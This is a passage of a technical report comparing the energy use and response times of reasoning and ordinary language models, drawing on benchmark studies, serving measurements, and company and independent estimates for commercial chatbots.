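The 97-fold increase came from the 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Reasoning models wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as ordinary ones on average, and 46 times as many in the most extreme case. If that extreme case was the HumanEval one, the energy per token must also have doubled. A likely cause is that the shorter answers in a run finish first, leaving the chip to process only a few very long ones.

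### How weak the ordinary models were

The comparison most favourable to reasoning is between the smallest reasoning model, which scored 83.2% on MATH-500, and the largest ordinary model, which scored 45.7%. The small model solved 5.7 times as many problems per watt-hour. However, the ordinary model performed worse than its size would suggest, so this ratio is not a reliable measure of the benefit of reasoning.

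Jin and colleagues say their ordinary models lack post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In its 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5, Alibaba said the chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, while the raw version scored 57.7%. The ordinary model in the energy test scored below Alibaba's figure even for the raw version, and far below its figure for the chat version, which most people would use.

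Other results from the same tests suggest problems with the ordinary models. The 14-billion-parameter model scored lower on code than the 7-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model also used 40% less energy on code than a model about a fifth of its size, which could hardly happen unless the smaller model wrote far more text. Raw models often keep writing after they have answered. Jin and colleagues found that the ordinary models' wrong answers included many unusually long ones, which they attribute to needless text.

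If the chat version were the baseline, the small reasoning model would have almost no advantage in accuracy, at 83.2% against 83.1%, but it might still use less energy. Assuming the chat version writes 500 tokens per problem and the small model writes 4,000, the product of parameters and tokens is 16 trillion for the chat version and 6 trillion for the small model. That product is a rough guide to how much weight data the chips must read. The energy comparison is an estimate, because none of these studies measured the chat version's energy use.

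The weak baseline also affects the average multipliers of 3.66 and 10.4, but the net direction is unclear. A chat model would write out more steps, using more than the 200 or so tokens typical of the raw models, which would lower the multiplier. It would also stop when finished, avoiding the energy used by run-on answers, which would raise the multiplier.

Comparisons among the reasoning models avoid this problem. On the hardest MATH-500 questions, moving to the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy from 46.2% to 71.6% and used an extra 0.4 Wh per question. Moving from there to the 32-billion-parameter model used another 0.6 Wh per question and made almost no difference to accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, using the 14-billion-parameter model instead of the 32-billion-parameter one cut energy use by a factor of 1.74 and lowered the score by 7.8 points.

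Jin and colleagues also calculated how much energy a system could save if it judged the difficulty of each question perfectly and sent the question to the suitable model that used the least energy. Using the largest model for every question took 2.20 kWh on MATH-500 and 2.03 kWh on LiveCodeBench. The system would use 1.75 kWh on each, saving 20% and 14% respectively.

### Eight answers at once or one after another

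The energy needed to sample several answers depends heavily on how the machine produces them. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, tested this with two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the chat version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Each model answered each question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, several times, and its most common answer was used as the final one. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions and energy use from separate runs on 100 of them, in which the chip produced all the answers to a question in one batch.

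| Answers per question | Phi-3-mini accuracy | Phi-3-mini energy | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% | 631 J | 51.4% | 596 J |
| 2 | 81.4% | 795 J | 51.4% | 670 J |
| 4 | 86.8% | 974 J | 61.2% | 802 J |
| 8 | 89.8% | 1,286 J | 69.8% | 975 J |

Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 ran on different chips, so only the changes within each model are comparable. Generating eight answers instead of one used about twice the energy with Phi-3-mini and 1.6 times with Qwen2.5. Generating a second answer uses more energy without improving accuracy, because the system keeps the first answer whenever the two disagree.

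Kashaniyan and Jannesari then ran both models on A100s and still generated eight answers, but in smaller batches. Two batches of four used about 1.6 times as much energy as one batch of eight, and four batches of two used 2.7 to 2.9 times as much. Generating the answers one at a time used 4.64 times as much for Phi-3-mini and 4.86 times as much for Qwen2.5. The total number of tokens varied by no more than 1%. When Phi-3-mini generated answers one at a time, its average power fell from 178 to 140 watts, but the work took six times as long.

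Voting helped much more here than in Jin and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5 answers correctly only about half the time, so for voting to add 18.4 points, either its wrong answers must usually have differed from one another, or it must have been fairly reliable on many questions and almost always wrong on others. This kind of voting works well when the answer is a single number.

Voting also added less energy here than in Jin and colleagues' tests. Kashaniyan and Jannesari ran one question at a time, so the chip had plenty of unused capacity and seven more answers added little. Jin and colleagues ran 16 questions in each batch, and their five answers used 2.63 times the energy on mathematics. On a busy server, the penalty for sampling in sequence should also shrink, because each answer can share a batch with other people's requests, but Kashaniyan and Jannesari did not test this.

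### Accuracy gained per watt-hour

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra energy gives a simple measure of value, but it is sensitive to the setup. For Qwen2.5, going from one answer to eight in a single batch added 18.4 points for an extra 0.105 Wh per question, or about 175 points per watt-hour. Producing the same eight answers one after another would use another watt-hour per question and lower the figure to about 17 points per watt-hour. For Phi-3-mini, the batched figure was 46 points per watt-hour, partly because the model already got 81% right and had less room to improve.

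The starting point can also affect the gain within one model. Phi-3-mini gained 57 points per watt-hour from its first three extra answers and 35 from the next four, while Qwen2.5 gained about 170 to 180 throughout. These figures aren't comparable with the 28.1 points per watt-hour that Jin and colleagues found for reasoning on code, because their study used harder questions and larger models.

Choosing how much a model reasons involves the same trade-off. Vellaisamy and colleagues limited three reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to 64, 256 or 1,024 reasoning tokens and tested them on MATH-500 and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The limit that gave the most accuracy per joule varied with the model and the test, and was not always the most accurate one. All three limits are far below the thousands of tokens that such models write without a limit, so the tests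 cover only the beginning of a normal reasoning chain.

### Why the wrong answers are the longest

In Jin and colleagues' tests, ordinary models wrote around 200 tokens per question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Reasoning models wrote much more when they were wrong than when they were right. Their correct answers were of similar length across all four model sizes and, apart from outliers, stayed below 12,000 tokens.

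Part of the reason is that hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. A model can stop once it finds a solution, but until then it tries other methods or rechecks the same step. Jin and colleagues found that reasoning models that were uncertain sometimes looped or wandered between lines of argument. Larger models wrote much shorter wrong answers, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that they detect a failing approach sooner. The length limit also contributes, because a model that reaches 32,768 tokens without finishing usually has no answer to give, so the longest possible chains nearly always count as wrong.

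Failures can therefore use much of the energy even when they are rare. Suppose a model solves four problems in 3,000 tokens each and spends 12,000 on a fifth problem that it gets wrong. It is right 80% of the time, but half its tokens go into the one failure. On a busy server, the failure's share of the energy would be even larger.

Jin and colleagues calculated that stopping every chain at 13,108 tokens would have saved 14% without lowering accuracy, but they chose that limit after seeing which answers were correct. An operator has to set the limit in advance, and on harder problems it would cut off some chains that would have ended in a correct answer.

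## Energy and waiting time on fully loaded servers

The ML.ENERGY Initiative, a research group at the University of Michigan, measures how much energy models use on busy servers. In January 2026, Chung and colleagues from the group published tests of 46 models on seven kinds of task, including image and video generation. They varied the batch size and the number of chips, testing 1,858 configurations in all.

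The researchers followed the method of *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) and ran the language models with vLLM on Nvidia H100 and B200 GPUs. In each run, they measured only while the batch was full, dividing the energy the GPUs used by the number of tokens the model generated in that time. This steady-state measurement leaves out the end of a run, when a GPU may be processing only a few long answers, as probably happened in the tests behind Jin and colleagues' 97-fold result.

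The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test with reasoning on, and ordinary chatbot requests with reasoning off. On B200s, each at its most efficient settings, the reasoning responses used an average of 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) and the chat responses 184 joules (0.05 Wh), a ratio of 25. The reasoning responses were about ten times as long, at 6,988 tokens against 717, so they must have used about 2.6 times as much energy per token.

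AI Energy Score's unbatched tests gave a similar average, with reasoning using 30 times as much energy, but the baseline answers in those tests were probably only ten tokens long. Here the baseline answers were complete replies, and a good part of the ratio comes from higher energy use per token.

### Qwen 3 32B and the memory calculation

Chung and colleagues also made the comparison within one model, Qwen 3 32B, on a single B200.

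| | Chat, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The ratio of 23 is the product of three factors: 11.2 for the extra tokens, 1.5 for the longer cache that the chip reads at each step, and 1.4 for the smaller batch. If a data centre's power supply is fixed, the number of responses it can complete falls by the same ratio. One megawatt of GPU power could complete about 10,500 of these chat responses per second, or 456 of the reasoning responses.

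The measurements agree well with the earlier calculation from memory size and bandwidth. The calculation estimated that memory could hold 124 requests of 7,000 tokens, and the largest batch in the tests was 128. It also implied that, in a batch of 128, the longer cache would add 0.105 joules per token if the chip drew 1,000 watts. The measured difference was 0.103 joules. The match is this close partly by luck. Real chips read memory more slowly than advertised, which makes the energy estimate too low, but they may also draw less than 1,000 watts while reading, which would make it too high.

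Tokens of both kinds each used about 0.13 joules more than the calculated minimum, probably because of prompt processing, software delays and hardware running below its advertised speed. Adding this amount to both minimums lowers their ratio at equal batch size from the predicted 2.4 to the measured 1.5.

For chat, the calculated limit was 1,456 simultaneous requests, far more than the 512 in the tests, but running more than 512 would have saved little. With 512 short requests in progress, reading memory takes about 0.026 milliseconds per token and arithmetic takes about 0.029, so arithmetic already limits the speed.

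### Batch size, number format and experts

Across the study, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The gain levels off once the chip is fully busy, which happened at around 512 requests per batch for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model completing code on one B200. DeepSeek R1, reasoning on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

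Batch size also affects whether 8-bit numbers save energy, as shown earlier for small and large batches. In medium batches of 17 to 64 requests, the 8-bit models were faster than the 16-bit ones in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only six. Long reasoning can keep batches in this range, since one H100 had room for only 64 requests to gpt-oss-120b.

Software can cancel the benefit of running a model at lower precision. The 8-bit version of a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model used more time and energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size, because vLLM could not split the 8-bit model's attention work in the same way. Some chips received longer requests than others, and the chips that finished first drew power while they waited.

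The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense Qwen 3 32B because it needs more GPUs to hold all its weights, even though it uses fewer parameters per token. Chung and colleagues expect that a dense model with 235 billion parameters would use far more energy per token than either.

### What the 25-fold figure includes and leaves out

Chung and colleagues changed both the task and the mode, so their ratio does not isolate the effect of reasoning. With reasoning off, Qwen 3 32B would probably have generated more tokens for a graduate-level science question than it did in a typical chat. If it had generated 1,500 tokens, each using at least as much energy as a chat token, the ratio would have been below 10 rather than 23.

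The 25-fold average also compares different groups of models. Twelve models or versions answered the science questions and 18 did the chat task. DeepSeek R1 and the gpt-oss models were only in the first group, and the Llama and Gemma models were only in the second. The difference in models seems to matter less than the change of task, because the ratio for Qwen 3 32B alone was nearly the same.

The results also describe servers at their most efficient. Demand for a real service rises and falls, so an operator with enough machines for the busiest hour will run many of them with half-empty batches at other times. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a public leaderboard that includes the reasoning tests, where readers can also look up less efficient settings.

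The measurements cover only the GPUs. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured the rest of the server. Its software reads the power sensors of the GPUs, CPUs and memory, takes the server's total from a meter on the server or rack, and matches each reading to prefill or decode. On servers with four H100s each, the GPUs typically used over 60% of the energy and the fans a few percent. If the GPUs' share is 60%, the 2,192 joules for a reasoning response from Qwen 3 32B correspond to about 3,650 joules, or 1 Wh, for the whole server.

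Niu, Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening the prompt from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per generated token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the pattern was almost the same for the GPUs alone and for the whole server. They did not compare reasoning on and off, but longer prompts enlarge the cache, as reasoning does, so their result suggests that measuring the whole server would hardly change the multiplier.

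Their tests also help explain why laboratory figures tend to be high. Software built for serving, such as vLLM, used 25% to 40% less energy per generated token than Transformers, a general-purpose library. Storing a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 8 bits cut energy use by about 30% at all three load levels tested. However, they mistakenly state that energy grows faster than model size. In their own example, a model with 70 times as many parameters used only 7.3 times as much energy per token.

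Some published figures cover more than the server. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* separates chip measurements from "all-in provisioned" figures, which divide a facility's whole power budget, including cooling and power delivery, by its token output. The provisioned figure is higher for the same machine and workload, so comparing one system's provisioned figure with another's chip measurement is misleading.

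### How long the user waits

In reasoning mode, the wait before the answer begins is roughly

**waiting time = time to process the prompt + reasoning tokens × time between tokens**

For a short question, the first term is small. Generating 7,000 reasoning tokens takes 140 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token and 350 seconds at 50 milliseconds. A visible answer of 500 tokens takes another 10 or 25 seconds, but the user can read it as it arrives.

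Slow generation is much less of a nuisance without reasoning. At 250 milliseconds per token, text appears at about 180 words a minute, only somewhat slower than most people read. At the same pace, a user would wait 29 minutes for 7,000 reasoning tokens.

### Trading speed for energy

An operator can usually make each response faster by putting fewer requests in a batch, but each token then uses more energy. The measurements for Qwen 3 32B allow a rough estimate of this tradeoff. Multiplying the energy per token by the batch size gives the energy of a decode step, and dividing that by the B200's power limit of 1,000 watts gives the shortest time the step can take.

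| | Energy per step | Least time per token | Least time per response | Energy per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, batch of 512 | 77 J | 77 ms | 48 s | 95 J |
| Chat, batch of 128 | 27 J | 27 ms | 17 s | 131 J |
| Reasoning, batch of 128 | 40 J | 40 ms | 281 s | 2,192 J |

For chat, responses finish nearly three times as fast with the smaller batch but use 38% more energy. The real gain in speed is probably a little smaller, because a chip handling fewer requests tends to draw less than its full power. For reasoning, users wait more than four and a half minutes for a complete response at the setting that uses the least energy.

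Chung and colleagues plot choices like these as a curve, with the time between tokens on one axis and the energy per token on the other. As the batch grows, tokens come more slowly but each uses less energy, until the server's memory is full and the curve ends. For long reasoning it ends at a smaller batch size than for chat, because fewer requests fit in memory. An operator who has promised a certain speed can look for the point on the curve that meets it with the least energy per token.

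A company may well choose a faster setting for reasoning than for chat, because users wait through the whole chain of reasoning before they see anything. Each reasoning token would then use more energy than in Chung and colleagues' main comparison, which used the most energy-efficient setting for each model regardless of delay.

Spreading a model over more chips can also speed it up. At the same batch size, adding B200s raised the energy per token in every case and shortened the time between tokens in 81% of cases. Adding H100s raised the energy in 93% of cases and shortened the time in every case. As with gpt-oss-120b, a larger batch can more than offset the added energy. The 8-bit reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B reached its lowest energy, about 0.4 joules per token, on four B200s, because two could not hold enough requests at once.

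The required speed also affects which generation of chip uses less energy. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The largest saving, 82%, was for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning. The H100 did best when the limit was tight. At 50 milliseconds, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model used less energy on two H100s than on one B200. The two H100s could serve 128 requests within the limit, while the B200 could serve 64.

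### Waiting times for commercial models

Outsiders cannot measure the energy use of closed commercial models, but they can time the models' responses. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives waiting times for OpenAI's model at each effort level in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests commercial models, publishes the same kind of figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The scores in the table come from its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work.

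| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: wait | GPT-6 Astra: score | Claude Fable 5.1: wait | Claude Fable 5.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 43 | 2.8 s | 38 |
| Medium | 5.9 s | 52 | 14.4 s | 43 |
| High | 36.7 s | 55 | 19.4 s | 47 |
| Extra high | 96.5 s | 55 | 75.9 s | 50 |
| Max | 200.4 s | 57 | 252.5 s | 49 |

GPT-6 Astra generated 45 to 49 tokens per second at every effort level, so nearly all of the difference in waiting time comes from the number of reasoning tokens. Multiplying the wait by the speed gives at most about 150 reasoning tokens at low effort and 9,000 at max. This is not an independent test of the waiting-time formula, because Artificial Analysis bases the thinking time on the average number of reasoning tokens over 60 varied prompts.

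The speed may be steady because requests at different effort levels share the same batches. These requests can still use different amounts of energy per token, since one with a longer cache takes up more of the machine's capacity.

Most of the improvement in GPT-6 Astra's score came at the lower effort levels. Going from low to medium added nine points to the score and about three seconds to the wait, while going from high to max added two points and nearly three minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 took more than three times as long at max effort as at extra high and scored one point lower, though a score difference that small could be due to chance.

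These waits are for single prompts. On long tasks, higher effort increases the time by a smaller factor. From low to max effort, GPT-6 Astra's wait on the prompts grew 65-fold, but its average time per task in the index grew sixfold, from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes. Its total output over the index grew about fivefold, from 10.3 to 54.3 million tokens. Many of those tasks take many steps, so the model writes a lot even at low effort.

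Faster generation does not always shorten the wait by much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 103 tokens per second for Anthropic's newer model, compared with 70 for Fable 5.1 at the same effort, but the wait fell by only 8%, to 232 seconds. The newer model evidently writes a longer chain. Multiplying speed by wait gives about 24,000 tokens, compared with 18,000 for the older model. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which should shorten waits at any given speed.

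These timings are approximate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the wait at low effort as 2.3 seconds rather than 2.8. The wait also depends on the cloud service. At max effort, the earlier Claude Fable 5 took 127 seconds to begin its answer on Microsoft's Azure, 141 on Anthropic's own service and 169 on Google's. Azure had the shortest wait even though it generated tokens slightly more slowly than the other two.

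### Paying for faster service

Claude Fable 5.2 normally costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that a fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Mowshowitz (2026) called it "a remarkably good deal" in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

At max effort, 24,000 reasoning tokens cost about 96 cents at the standard price and $1.92 in fast mode. If the full speed-up applies, the wait falls from 232 seconds to about 93, so the user pays around 0.7 cents more for each second saved. Lowering the effort can be a better way to save time. With Claude Fable 5.1, going from max to extra high cut the wait from 253 seconds to 76 and the average cost of a task in the index from $12.99 to $10.85.

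OpenAI sells a wider range of speeds. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same standard prices as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other rates in the table come from TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

| Service | Price relative to standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.5 | $20 |
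| Background, within eight hours | 0.6 | $24 |
| Background, within two hours | 0.7 | $28 |
| Standard | 1 | $40 |
| Fast | 2 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | 3 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 6 | $240 |

The price of a faster tier is a poor guide to its energy use. In the Qwen example, a smaller batch made chat nearly three times as fast and used 38% more energy. A company could also speed up its service with more chips per model, newer chips or speculative decoding. Newer chips and speculative decoding can also reduce energy per token. For a slower tier, an operator can hold background requests until its servers have room in their batches. Those requests would then use little extra energy, because the chips have to read the weights for the other requests anyway.

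## Estimates and company figures for commercial chatbots

Only the companies that run closed models, and their cloud providers, can measure the models' energy use directly. Everyone else has to rely on the few figures companies publish, calculate from assumptions about the hardware, or infer energy use from how quickly a service responds. Several of these methods give 0.2 to 0.4 Wh for an ordinary chat answer. Estimates for answers with reasoning range from about 3 Wh to almost 40 Wh.

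### Google's fleet measurement

The most detailed company figure comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

They identified every model behind the app, including the helper models that rank, classify and route prompts, and measured the electricity at the power supplies of the machines assigned to each one. They then added the data centre's overhead and divided the total for a day or longer by the number of prompts in that period. The result is an average, because they did not meter individual prompts.

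The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the total, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in case of a surge or a failure added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion added another 0.02 Wh. The total excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated that a typical benchmark, which counts only the AI chips and only in the most efficient 10% of data centres, would give 0.10 Wh. Their full count is 2.4 times as high, partly because the machines are less busy than benchmark machines and partly because it includes equipment not counted in benchmarks.

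### Why a median says little about reasoning

Google's "median prompt" figure is the average energy per prompt for one model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and added up their prompts in that order until they reached half of the total. They published the average for the model at that point.

They chose this method because a few prompts that have very high token counts or run on little-used machines use a disproportionate share of the energy and would distort a simple average. The method suits describing a typical prompt, but it removes most of the effect of reasoning.

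Suppose 80 of every 100 prompts go to a light model that averages 0.24 Wh, and 20 go to a reasoning model that averages 4 Wh. The published figure would be 0.24 Wh, although the true average is 0.99 Wh and reasoning accounts for 81% of the energy. If the reasoning model's energy use per prompt then doubled, the true average would rise to 1.79 Wh, but the published figure would not change.

If the light model sometimes reasons, those prompts raise its average, but the published figure doesn't separate them from the rest. Oviedo and colleagues note that Google didn't report the length of the answers or the mix of models.

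The method also affects how to read Google's best-known claim, that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. This implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. They list mixture-of-experts designs, more compact number formats and smaller models such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains to imitate its larger ones, among the likely causes.

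Moving prompts to a smaller model can lower this kind of median abruptly. If a light model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a heavy one uses 3 Wh, raising the light model's share from 49% to 51% of prompts cuts the median 15-fold but the average by only 3%. Google did not say how much of its reduction came from such shifts, so the 33-fold fall does not show that any particular model became 33 times more efficient.

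### Altman's average and other company figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. An average rises when some answers are very long, so it could in principle be more informative about reasoning than a median. But Altman did not say which models, machines or period he had counted, and Elsworth and colleagues conclude that his figure is not comparable with others.

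The average of 0.34 Wh per query is consistent with quite different shares of queries using reasoning. Assuming a reasoning answer uses 4 Wh, the share is about 1% if an ordinary answer uses 0.3 Wh and about 5% if it uses 0.15 Wh. The average predates GPT-5, which brought automatic reasoning to far more users.

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published an assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model that gave the emissions and water use of a 400-token response. Mistral Large 2 is not a reasoning model, so the assessment does not show how many times reasoning would multiply those figures.

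Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how the energy use of its models compares. Salesforce may be a partial exception, since it added energy and emissions data to the fact sheets for its own models in July, according to Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices* (2026). In November, Mukherjee's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (2026) discussed the water figure from Google's 2025 study.

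### Calculating energy from arithmetic

Independent researchers can at least publish the assumptions behind their estimates. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimated that a query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main non-reasoning model, uses about 0.3 Wh.

Epoch AI's calculation starts from a guess that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter needs about two arithmetic operations, so an answer of 500 tokens needs about 100 trillion. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second, but Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 10% of this when answering queries, so the query uses the equivalent of about one second of one chip's time. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws at most about 1,500 watts and typically 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, that is 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh.

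The assumption that chips run at 10% of full speed is one of the weakest. Epoch AI checked it against the prices many companies charge for access to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. At full speed, a million tokens would cost about 22 cents in rented chip time, but customers paid $3.50 on average. At that price, sellers would break even if the chips ran at about 6% of full speed. With other plausible assumptions, the energy estimate could be as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 4 Wh.

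Epoch AI's figure is a tenth of Alex de Vries's earlier, much-quoted estimate of 3 Wh, published in 2023. De Vries assumed older chips and, more importantly, 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query. Long answers therefore use much more energy even without reasoning, and so do long prompts. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000.

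Epoch AI's only evidence on reasoning was an informal test on a small sample of one researcher's chats, in which OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If a reasoning model were the same size as GPT-4o, this would raise the estimate to about 0.7 Wh. The calculation assumes that every token needs the same energy, so it leaves out the extra energy per token that comes from longer caches and smaller batches.

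### Simulating a busy data centre

Oviedo and colleagues replaced the assumed 10% with test results showing how many tokens per second a busy server produces. Their study, which appeared in the journal *Joule*, uses this equation:

**Wh per query = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power in kilowatts × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The full equation also has a factor for future efficiency gains, which Oviedo and colleagues set to 1 for present-day estimates.

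A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kW, and about 70% of that, or 7.14 kW, in typical use. If it produces 2,300 tokens per second across all its requests, and the PUE is 1.2, an answer of 300 tokens uses

(1.2 ÷ 3.6) × 7.14 × 300 ÷ 2,300 = 0.31 Wh

This matches the study's median for ordinary queries because the throughput of 2,300 was chosen here to reproduce it. Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times for each model, drawing the answer length, power and PUE at random from plausible ranges. They pooled the results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, assuming that leading commercial models are similar in size. The middle half of the results for ordinary queries lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

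Long queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used a median of 3.91 Wh, and the middle half used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. They used 13 times as much energy as short queries, but their median length was 17 times as great, so they used about a quarter less energy per output token. This is probably because the work of processing the prompt is spread over more output.

Chung and colleagues found that on fully loaded servers, each token of Qwen 3 32B's reasoning responses used 2.1 times as much energy as a chat token. In the summary of their *Joule* article, Oviedo and colleagues attribute the high energy use of long queries partly to servers handling fewer requests at once, but their simulation includes little of this effect. Its throughput data stop at answers of 4,000 tokens, and they hold throughput constant for longer answers. They say that this probably underestimates the energy of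 very long answers.

The assumption affects most of the long-query estimate. With the study's exponential distribution of lengths, 57% of long answers exceed 4,000 tokens, and those answers contain 89% of the tokens. If each token in a long answer used 2.1 times as much energy as one in a short answer, as with Qwen 3 32B, the long query would use about 11 Wh instead of 3.91 Wh. This is a rough upper estimate, because models with smaller caches lose less throughput.

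The median is also lower because one of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is not a reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the simulation gives 10.6 Wh per long query. None of these figures includes the energy used by idle machines or spare capacity. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for these and for networking when they estimate the total for a whole fleet. Adding 31% to the medians would give 0.41 Wh for an ordinary query and 5.1 Wh for a long one.

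### Do laboratory tests overstate energy 4 to 20 times?

Oviedo and colleagues compared their simulation with published figures, some of which they adjusted to H100 chips and 8-bit numbers. The table shows most of the comparisons, including one with a figure from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Published figure | Reported Wh | Simulated Wh | Reported ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
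| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| ML.ENERGY, DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning | 20.9 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| IEA, DeepSeek-R1 with short answers | 2.25 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| De Vries, average ChatGPT query | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
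| IEA, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |

The claim that figures from outside production conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 comes from the last four rows. Only the AI Energy Score figure is a laboratory measurement of a model. The IEA and de Vries figures are estimates.

Even for that one test, the size of the overstatement depends on the comparison. AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh, which Oviedo and colleagues divided by 1.7 because 8-bit numbers make a server faster. But AI Energy Score processes one prompt at a time, and Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models often used more energy in small batches. Without dividing by 1.7, the overstatement would be 19-fold. Elsworth and colleagues put the difference between two sets of measurements of the same Llama model at only sixfold.

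All four rows also concern ordinary queries. They support the view that unbatched tests give energy figures several times too high, but dividing a laboratory figure for reasoning by 4 or 20 would not reliably estimate its energy use in production.

The table has only one direct check on long reasoning, and it is approximate. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied this by 2.8, because the B200 is 2.8 times as fast as the H100, which gives about 21 Wh. But a B200 also draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so a fairer conversion would roughly double the measured figure, to about 15 Wh. Both converted figures lie within the middle half of the simulated results, 4.29 to 21.7 Wh. However, the measured answers averaged 11,287 tokens, more than twice the simulated median, and the measurement counted only the GPUs' energy.

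All eight authors work for Microsoft, which runs data centres and sells AI services. They warn policymakers against "alarmist claims" based on narrow benchmarks. They used open models and public data rather than Microsoft's own meter readings, so outsiders can check the work, but it adds no new company measurements. The best independent support for their results is the agreement with ML.ENERGY on ordinary queries.

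### Inferring energy from response times

Outsiders can time a closed model through its API, the interface that developers use. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used such timings to estimate energy for 30 models. They calculate

**energy = response time × the request's share of server power × PUE**

where the response time is the delay before the answer starts plus the time to write it. They assumed that a large model runs on a server with eight H100 or H200 chips, which handles eight requests at once and draws about half its maximum power. Each request therefore gets about a sixteenth of 10.2 kW, or 0.7 kW after adding Azure's overhead. The estimate of 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o corresponds to about two seconds at that power, and the 7.03 Wh for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to about 35 seconds.

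The results include Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, which Anthropic called extended thinking. They also include DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek used to build R1. The output lengths in the table seem to cover only the visible answer, with reasoning counted as part of the delay.

| Input and output tokens | Claude, off | Claude, on | Ratio | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Ratio |
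|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 | 0.84 Wh | 3.49 Wh | 4.2 | 3.51 Wh | 23.8 Wh | 6.8 |
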